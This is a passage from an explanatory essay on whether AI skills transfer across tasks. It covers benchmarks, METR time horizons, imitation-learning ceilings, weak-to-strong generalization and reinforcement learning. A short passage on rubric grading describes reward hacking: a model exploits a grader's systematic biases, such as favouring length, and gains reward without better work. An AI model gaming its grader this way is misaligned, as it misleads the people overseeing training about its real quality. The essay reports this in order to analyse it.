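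The name is a play on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had mocked on social media, such as miscounting or failing to follow simple instructions, and wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no special knowledge and would make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get it wrong in four attempts. Selecting questions this way makes the exam good at finding weaknesses, but models fail more often on it than they would on ordinary easy questions.

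The final exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). To pass a family, a model must answer all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8 per cent of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4 per cent of families. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7 per cent and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 per cent. The top five solved every family at least once, but a lucky guess, such as at the number of mugs in a picture, could count as solving one.

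Astra's mistakes must be concentrated in a few families, because it gave 16 correct answers in a row for 92.4 per cent of all families. If it had the same 2.2 per cent chance of error on every answer, it would have done so only about 70 per cent of the time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that even an error rate this small can ruin a task with many steps. That depends on the steps, because a model with concentrated errors may do a long series of familiar steps quite reliably and then fail repeatedly at one that involves a picture.

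Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths account for 31 per cent of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23 per cent. Images accompany 316 of the 544 questions, so models were wrong at least 1.9 times as often on questions with images as on those without. More reasoning helped much less with these visual errors than with errors on text, as we would expect if the model misreads the picture before it starts to reason.

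This helps explain how Gemini 4 Carbon can score 99.09 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and still fail a fifth of these families. In the games, models receive each grid as text, so they don't need vision. People play the same games on a screen, which suits them better.

People also make mistakes on the exam. Four people tried each original question, and Kelly and colleagues kept it only if at least three got it right. Even so, these people averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, less than the best models. Most of their errors were probably careless. We can't tell whether people are more consistent than Astra, because we have no comparable figure for people giving 16 answers in a row.

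The errors on text look more like unreliable execution than a lack of transfer, because the models often solve the same question on another attempt and do better when they reason for longer. The visual errors are better evidence of limited transfer, because models evidently still can't count mugs reliably after years of progress in mathematics and programming. Developers may have to train that ability separately. But an excellent mathematician with poor eyesight might also make mistakes with a photograph, and that would not show that she couldn't learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

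## Does skill on checkable problems carry over to work that needs judgement?

As far as anyone can measure, skill on checkable problems carries over only partly to work that needs judgement. Models' results on checkable tasks are improving very fast. Models have also become better at some work that needs judgement, such as designing tests for other AI systems, but they still do it worse than experienced people. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from transfer, because developers also train models directly on open-ended work.

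Researchers argue about this form of transfer more than any other because much valued work, such as drafting contracts, has no quick check that reinforcement learning could use. Unless training on mathematics and code also improves judgement, developers need another source of reward, and models may remain far better at proving theorems than at deciding which ones are worth proving. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that AI systems had produced a run of new mathematical proofs, but also that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

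AI companies have a special interest in judgement about research. *TastyBench*, a project to measure this "research taste", treats it as a multiplier on computing power because a lab that picks the right experiments learns more from the same number of chips. Progress in AI research is usually easier to count than to judge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that the pace of development at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but it measured that pace by scores on well-specified tests, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

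### Rewards for work without a clear answer

Where no program can check the answer, developers have to reward a model according to somebody's opinion. Preference tuning is one way to do this. Another is to have a language model grade each answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For a contract clause, the rubric might give three points for saying who bears a loss, two for setting a time limit and one for plain wording. The reward is then

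r = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 if the grader thinks the clause meets it and 0 if not. A clause that names the party and the time limit in dreadful prose scores 5/6. Each criterion is easier to judge than the quality of the whole clause, but somebody has to think of the criteria beforehand. A clause could meet all three and still contradict the rest of the contract.

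Graders make mistakes, and the kind of mistake matters more than the number. If a grader picks the better of two answers with probability q and its errors are random, its rewards still favour better answers. The signal is only 2q − 1 times as strong as a perfect grader's, so training needs roughly 1/(2q − 1)² times as many comparisons. A grader that is right 77 per cent of the time needs about 3.4 times as many, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time needs 25 times as many. Developers can compensate for random errors with more computing, though this is expensive.

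Systematic mistakes in grading do more damage when a model is trained with more computing power. If a grader gives longer answers higher scores regardless of quality, the model learns to write long answers, and its rewards go up while the quality of its work does not. Researchers call this reward hacking. A model tries so many answers in training that it is likely to find any consistent weakness in the grader, and each reward it gets by exploiting that weakness makes it more likely to do so again.

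Something similar can happen when a model merely tries to satisfy its critics. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes in One Useful Thing how he asked Claude Fable 5.2 to choose an unsolved question in his field, write a paper on it and have other agents criticise the result. The model found that when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1, registrations rose about 17 per cent. On first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything.

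He also had it turn a famously hard literature course from 1941 into a website. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model corrected each fault within minutes of his complaint but found none of them itself.

### Can models tell good research from bad?

A grading model must notice such faults to teach another model to avoid them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge AI safety research proposals, using experienced researchers' preferences as the standard.

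Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare one researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not been in the same discussion.

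At first the researchers agreed with each other's preferences 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68 per cent, but only for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77 per cent of those preferences.

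Data of this kind takes a long time to produce. Going by the paper's schedule, scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the benchmark, whereas a coding test can produce a clearer signal in seconds.

Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models tested, agreeing with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent and the researchers scored 77 per cent, so Fable 5 covered about 37 per cent of the distance from chance to the researchers' score. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, getting half of the guesses right, the researchers would know the answer to 54 per cent of the pairs and Fable 5 to 20 per cent.

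With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points in either direction, so Fable 5 might be able to work out the answer for anywhere from none of the pairs to 40 per cent of them, and be guessing on the rest. Its lead over the other models could also be luck, because the best of 19 models guessing independently would typically score about 60 per cent. But Fable 5's score rose by 12 points between low and maximum reasoning effort on two versions of the test, which random guessing would not often produce. It rose from 48 to 60 per cent on the original and from 46 to 58 on a harder version that showed it one proposal at a time.

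The results for other models are better evidence about transfer. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general agentic tasks, yet both scored near chance on this benchmark. What they learned from those tasks did not help them much, although the benchmark is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60 per cent come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. Fable 5 may therefore judge research better than its overall score suggests, with this one bias lowering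 the score.

The same habit would make it a poor grader, because a model trained on its rewards would learn to write proposals that echo the question, whether or not the research was worth doing. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Giving models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some of them, but their explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

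The benchmark is also limited because nobody ran the proposed studies to see which gave better results, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could be right.

Another comparison is more favourable to the models. Wenbo's *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic measure in which models propose the next step in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposals beat the human researcher's in 50 per cent of cases, and those from Claude Mythos, a stronger model, did so in 60 per cent. A score of 50 per cent here means the model matches the researcher, whereas on TASTE it means the model does no better than chance. Both results can be correct, because a model partway through a session can see what the last experiment showed and has to choose only one step. A proposal for a whole project requires guessing at results that nobody has yet.

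### METR's tests of judgement

METR is best known for measuring how long a task AI can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

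Choosing a 50 per cent success rate makes a large difference to the time horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in December 2025 Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. The same curve would put its 95 per cent horizon at about two minutes.

By early 2026, the best models were too good for the existing tasks to measure their abilities well. The suite described by METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people an estimated eight hours or more. Understanding AI pointed out in April that Claude Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its abilities.

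On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its new suite includes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

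The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if the times were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

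Even an accurate time horizon would be a poor measure of judgement, because a model could complete a week of METR's tasks without having to decide whether the work was a good idea. Writing about its original task suite, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments" (quoted in Witkin, *Against the METR graph*). None of the tasks in that suite involved working with other agents, and very few penalised mistakes.

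METR therefore added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They rated Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Yet METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Both findings can be true if the bar means a competent design and METR would run only a better one. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

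The models have clearly improved at designing evaluations, but we can't calculate a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months from two grades a year apart. METR has few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, one of its researchers, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. We also can't tell from the grades whether the improvement came from transfer or from direct training on open-ended research tasks.

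Judgement can also matter when the result is easy to check. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, which is easy to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

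METR estimated that each 1 per cent took human contributors about 16 hours of work, and contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The contest's organiser judged about 70 per cent of the models' ideas usable, though many were unoriginal. Because each success follows so many failures, better judgement about what to try would save people and models a lot of time and computing. These models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, which may do better.

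### Real work inside AI companies

AI companies can also study how models perform on work their own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that reads session records and labels whether the agent succeeded, excluding uncertain cases. A person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Researchers seldom handed over high-level planning, which made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

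OpenAI's follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for work that agents did on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents did better at communication than at some kinds of programming, even though a program can test code more easily than it can check a report to colleagues. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure. These results suggest that the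 lack of an automatic check is not the main obstacle, but OpenAI's infrastructure may be much harder to work on than the programs in most benchmarks, and a short status report may need little judgement. Agents still had trouble with research judgement and with planning experiments.

The author and investor Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such data undermine forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He estimates that agents reach 80 per cent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He compared these task lengths, or horizons, with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Among models that METR had measured, the 80 per cent horizon doubled with every five points on the index. Extending that pattern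 to newer models gives horizons of between six and nine hours, 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. The horizons in the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, were too high by a factor of more than 100.

Naam is right that METR's horizons don't show how long a job one can safely give an agent at work. But several things other than poor judgement contribute to the gap. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times are for experts and the difference is tenfold, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold.

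Agents at work also face stricter standards. A benchmark may accept any code that passes its tests, while a colleague can reject working code because it is badly written. METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects, agents from early 2025 often wrote working code that nobody could use without changes. For example, the code had too few tests or ignored the project's formatting rules.

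Missing context is another likely cause. METR's tasks come with everything needed to complete them, but a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last week or on how a team likes to run its experiments. A skilled person on her first day would struggle with such a request too. Naam's adjustment covers ambiguous requests, but a request can be clear to the team and still leave out information an outsider would need.

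Some who accept the gap think it only delays progress. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would make up a factor of 33 in about 18 months and a factor of 100 in two years. Naam replies that the horizon for real work is growing more slowly than the forecasts, so the gap is getting wider.

OpenAI's figures support him at 80 per cent success but much less at 50 per cent. If we apply METR's curve to them, taking three and six hours as typical lengths for the two groups of tasks, the 50 per cent horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October. It doubles every five months, somewhat slower than METR's trend. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Agents finished many more of the long tasks but became only slightly more reliable on short ones. These estimates are rough because each curve is based on two points, and they are least certain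 for short tasks, which are far outside the range of the data.

The tasks may also have changed between March and October. OpenAI's September post describes researchers giving agents more complex and higher-level work as the year went on. If October's three-hour tasks were harder than March's, these figures understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could find out by giving its newest models the same requests its researchers made in March.

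## Must a model that learns from human data stop at human level?

Developers depend heavily on human examples for tasks where no program can check the work. In practice, a model trained on these examples can outperform everyone it learned from, because it can avoid mistakes that people make independently and combine what different people know. It provably can't do so in one idealised case, where it simply reproduces the mixture of what people write. Imitation alone also can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes or supply a skill that nobody has.

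### The argument for a ceiling

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that an imitating system "is not in general intended to outperform the expert". This describes an aim and doesn't prove that the system can't outperform the expert. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can't in a simple case.

Suppose k people answer questions, and each answer in the training data comes from one of them, picked at random. Let fᵢ(y | x) be the probability that person i gives answer y to question x. Training looks for the model f with the smallest

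loss(f) = −E[log f(y | x)]

where E is the average over the questions and answers in the data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the average of the people's:

f̂(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x)

Now give each answer a score, and let R be the average score. If the model answers by drawing from the probabilities it has learned, then

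R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

The ceiling follows from this last line, because a mixture's score is the average of the scores that went into it, and an average can't exceed the largest of them. If three people get 50, 60 and 70 per cent of the questions right, the model gets 60 per cent, which is worse than the best person's score.

This may apply to whole passages as well as single answers. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that a model with a low enough loss writes passages that no checking program of a given type and limited size can distinguish from the training text. Such a model should also reproduce the mistakes people made in that text.

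But the proof by Zhang and colleagues relies on two assumptions that often fail. One is that the model draws its answers from exactly the probabilities it learned. The other is that every person is equally likely to answer every question, so that lawyers write as much about medicine as doctors do.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, by the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), raises another objection to the argument, which is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the page only had to choose the primes and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factorise the number to predict what follows, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the primes are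 large. Similarly, scientists write down what their experiment showed, while a model has to predict the result from the description of the method.

In the formula, fᵢ is what a person would answer given only x. Real authors know things they have not yet written down, so a model that predicted their text perfectly would have to be far better than any person at inferring them.

Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and several readers objected to the comparison. One pointed out that we can infer little about the loss a particular model will reach from the lowest possible loss. Yudkowsky confirmed a narrower reading, that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. That answers the claim that human data must impose a cap, but it doesn't show that any model exceeds human ability.

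Models surpassed people at next-word prediction itself years ago. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages from the web. The participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3, and even a model with 125 million weights beat every one of them. The seven participants who made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, did no better than the rest.

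Much of this advantage comes from memory. Oh and Linzen (2025) point out in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than a person to know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, and it can also recall a word exactly from thousands of words earlier. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at predicting the next token and still be poor at planning.

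A study of neuroscience papers comes closer to Yudkowsky's example. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts from recent papers and made a copy of each with altered findings. Models and human experts had to pick the real abstract from each pair. A model's choice was the version whose text was more predictable to it, and the models were right 81.4 per cent of the time on average. The 171 human experts were right 63.4 per cent of the time, or 66.2 per cent counting only answers from those who rated their own expertise on the item highest. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods too. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

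This is good evidence that a model can combine findings from a literature too large for anyone to read. But choosing between two results is easier than coming up with the right one, and much easier than thinking of the experiment.

### A model can know better than it plays

Even a perfect predictor of human text would write like a human if it were only asked to continue the text. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who correctly guesses which mistakes her character will make. She doesn't have to be as error-prone as the character, but the audience still sees the mistakes she acts out.

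In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found something like this in Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. They collected over a million positions in which the model blunders when it imitates a weak player but finds the best move when it imitates a strong one. Then they tested whether simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal states. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate whether the model was imitating weak players or strong ones.

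Next the researchers retrained only Maia-2's final layer, which turns its internal states into moves. When set to the lowest ratings, the model then found the best move in 82.8 per cent of new positions, up from 14.4 per cent, so its internal states already contained the information it needed. But Maia-2 had learned from players of all levels, and the researchers chose positions where it could already find the best move at the highest setting. The experiment shows that imitation can hide ability, but it doesn't show that Maia-2 contained any knowledge that the strongest players it learned from lacked.

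### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model could outperform the strongest players it had learned from, which they call transcendence. Their explanation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how a model chooses from its learned probabilities. At temperature τ, the usual method replaces each probability p with a value proportional to p^(1/τ), so a temperature of 1 changes nothing. If a model gives one move a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the first to about 98 per cent. Near zero, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

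The proof that a model can't beat its best teacher assumes that the model samples from the average of its teachers' answers. Lowering the temperature makes the model favor likelier answers, so the proof no longer applies. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats its best teacher at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always choosing the likeliest answer beats that teacher. Choosing the likeliest answer is, in effect, taking a vote among the people the model learned from.

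The researchers trained small models, with 50 million weights, on games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, and two others had rating caps of 1300 and 1500. The models received the moves as text, with no board and no rules, and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

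At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions but helped a lot in a few, as we would expect if it mainly removed occasional blunders.

The model capped at 1500 did not beat its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked diversity. In positions that came up often, stronger players chose from a narrower range of moves, and a vote is less useful when everyone votes the same way. They compare a player rated 1000 to a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, and say the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000.

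Three datasets are limited evidence for this, and there is another possible explanation. Two models trained on games by very different players ended up at about 1500, and the third could not get beyond it, so 1500 may be the best a model of this size can play without seeing the board. Training a much larger model on the same games would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Voting in numbers

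Suppose each position in a game offers one good move and one bad one. Three players each choose the bad move in 30 per cent of positions, and each player always makes the same choice in the same position. A model that copies a randomly chosen player in each position will also be right 70 per cent of the time.

If their mistakes are independent, all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of positions, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right in 78.4 per cent. With 11 such players, the majority would be right in about 92 per cent.

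If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Real players are somewhere in between. The middle row of the table assumes that all players make the same mistake in 20 per cent of positions, and that each makes separate mistakes in another 10 per cent.

| Players' mistakes | Each player | Model that draws from the mixture | Majority of three | Majority of very many |
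|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 70% | 70% | 78.4% | Nearly 100% |
| **Two-thirds shared** | 70% | 70% | 76.6% | Nearly 80% |
| **All shared** | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Adding players removes only the mistakes they don't share, and voting can even make play worse. When two of the three players fall into the same trap, a model that copies one of them at random finds the right move a third of the time, while a model that follows the majority never does.

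Random mistakes are easier to remove than habitual ones. If a single player finds the right move 70 per cent of the time in every position, the right move is always the most likely one, and a model trained only on that player's games would make no mistakes if sampled at a low enough temperature.

### Three ways to combine what people know

Voting is only one way a model can outperform its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. To study them, the researchers built a large network of facts about invented people and places, so that no language model could already have learned them. Simulated experts, each with partial knowledge, wrote paragraphs about these facts, and the researchers trained models on the paragraphs.

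Skill denoising is the voting that Zhang and colleagues described. In the experiment, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. When 100 experts were each right about 20 per cent of the facts, the trained model answered over 80 per cent correctly at zero temperature, but stayed close to the experts' level at a temperature of 1. A minority of correct experts can be enough because about 20 experts give the right answer to a typical question, and far fewer agree on any particular wrong one.

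Skill selection means taking each answer from people who know the subject. Suppose lawyers answer 90 per cent of legal questions correctly and 50 per cent of medical ones, and doctors do the reverse. Each profession scores 70 per cent on an even mix of questions. If lawyers write nine-tenths of the text about law, and doctors nine-tenths of the text about medicine, a model that simply reproduces the mixture scores 86 per cent in both subjects (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50). It doesn't need a low temperature to do this, because the second assumption of the ceiling argument doesn't hold here. In the experiment, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, given enough experts who mostly kept to their own areas.

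Skill generalization produces answers that none of the experts could give. For example, one expert might know which town a composer was born in, and another which country the town is in, while the model has to name the country where the composer was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions of this kind, always with both facts from the same area of expertise. On questions that combined facts from different areas, it scored 34 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. It recalled the single facts almost perfectly but had difficulty combining them. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised the score to 37 per cent, and letting the model write out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, raised it to over 60 per cent. Each step then requires only something that one of the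 experts knows.

Denoising, selection and generalization each depend on a particular kind of diversity in the data. Denoising needs people who make different mistakes, and selection needs people with different expertise who write mostly about what they know. For generalization, the number of different two-step examples mattered most. Adding a billion pages by people with the same training and opinions might therefore help very little.

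Denoising and selection can only return answers that somebody already has. A model that did both perfectly would match the best available specialist on every question, so it would know far more than any one person but be no better than the specialist in her own field. Generalization can produce new answers, but they still have to follow from what people jointly know. How much that limits a model depends on the subject. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that are already written down, so in principle a model could prove a great many new theorems by combining known steps. But it can't work out a new compound's boiling point this way if the answer depends on something nobody has measured.

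### Learning from a weaker teacher

OpenAI researchers, including Sutskever, studied a related problem in 2023. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure of success, the performance gap recovered, as

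PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the copy trained on correct answers 90, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that imitated the teacher perfectly would score 60 and recover none of it.

The students almost always outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost nothing. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent.

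The students did well partly because they imitated their teachers imperfectly. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student would copy its teacher exactly and recover nothing. In some runs with a large gap between teacher and student, the student improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes. In later image-recognition experiments, reported in *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the share recovered fell steadily as the gap between teacher and student widened. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the teacher must be reasonably good and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

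These experiments show that a model trained on poor labels can outperform the teacher that produced them. They are weaker evidence that models can outperform people, because GPT-4 had probably learned most of the relevant skills in pretraining, from text by people who were much better at the tasks than its teacher. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that superhuman abilities might be harder to draw out, because the model would not have seen examples of them.

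### Mistakes everyone makes and skills nobody has

In 1980, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. We now know that a bacterium causes many of them. A model trained only on the medical literature of that time would have learned the wrong explanation. At a low sampling temperature, which favors the most common answer, it would have given that explanation more consistently than the doctors did. Selecting the best specialists would not have helped, since they believed it too. Combining scattered facts could have helped only if the right clues were already in print. More articles by the same doctors would mostly have repeated the error, and somebody had to examine patients to discover the mistake.

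Skills missing from the training data pose a similar problem. The chess models that learned from weak players stopped at a rating of about 1500, more than a thousand points below the strongest human players. A vote among beginners can remove their blunders, but it can't produce a plan that no beginner would think of. Zhang and colleagues say their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability, and Abreu and colleagues don't include the discovery of new skills in their taxonomy.

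A model that only imitates people, then, is still limited wherever people share an error or lack a skill, unless the answer follows from things they already know. To get past that limit, it needs information that is not in the human text, such as the results of experiments or of its own attempts at a problem. Developers now supply some of that information by training models through trial and reward, and the argument for a ceiling does not cover this kind of training.

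## Does reinforcement learning add abilities the model did not have?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can add abilities, but in many published experiments on language models it mainly made them more reliable at problems they could already solve occasionally. It most clearly added abilities when the training problems required a new skill and the model could earn some reward while it was still bad at them. This matters because RL is the main proposal for getting models beyond what they can learn from human examples. If RL only makes a model produce its best imitations more often, most of the limits of imitation remain.

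### Learning from results instead of examples

Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a Go program that wins with a move no expert would consider gets the same reward as one that wins conventionally, and nothing in its training favours human play.

The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017), which began with random moves and played nearly five million games against itself in three days. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network had suggested, so DeepMind trained the network to suggest the search's choices and to predict the eventual winner, which improved the search. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Another network, which DeepMind trained on experts' games,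 predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network but played worse. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, used the same method to beat the leading programs at chess and shogi.

Go suits this method unusually well because a computer can simulate it perfectly, every game has a clear winner, and the program can play as often as its owners can afford. Buckman doubted in Barber's survey that most real tasks have the first two properties. Self-play also keeps the opponent equally strong, so the program wins about half its games and always has both successes and failures to learn from.

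David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton want to extend the approach far beyond games. In their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data is approaching its limits as a source of progress and that agents should learn from long streams of their own experience. Rewards would come from measurable consequences. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep rather than from someone's opinion of its advice. That would supply rewards in fields where no program can check an answer, but sleep depends on many things besides the assistant's advice, and a useful signal might take months to appear.

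*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also emphasizes two differences between language and Go. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. Random text would almost never solve an equation, so developers start RL from a pretrained model, which can produce attempts that get rewarded. But pretraining also steers the model towards familiar kinds of reasoning, and attempts that stray far from these usually turn into nonsense and get no reward. Yue and colleagues suspect that this keeps the model within the range of what it could do before RL.

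### One attempt or 256

Researchers test this suspicion by giving a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, so researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

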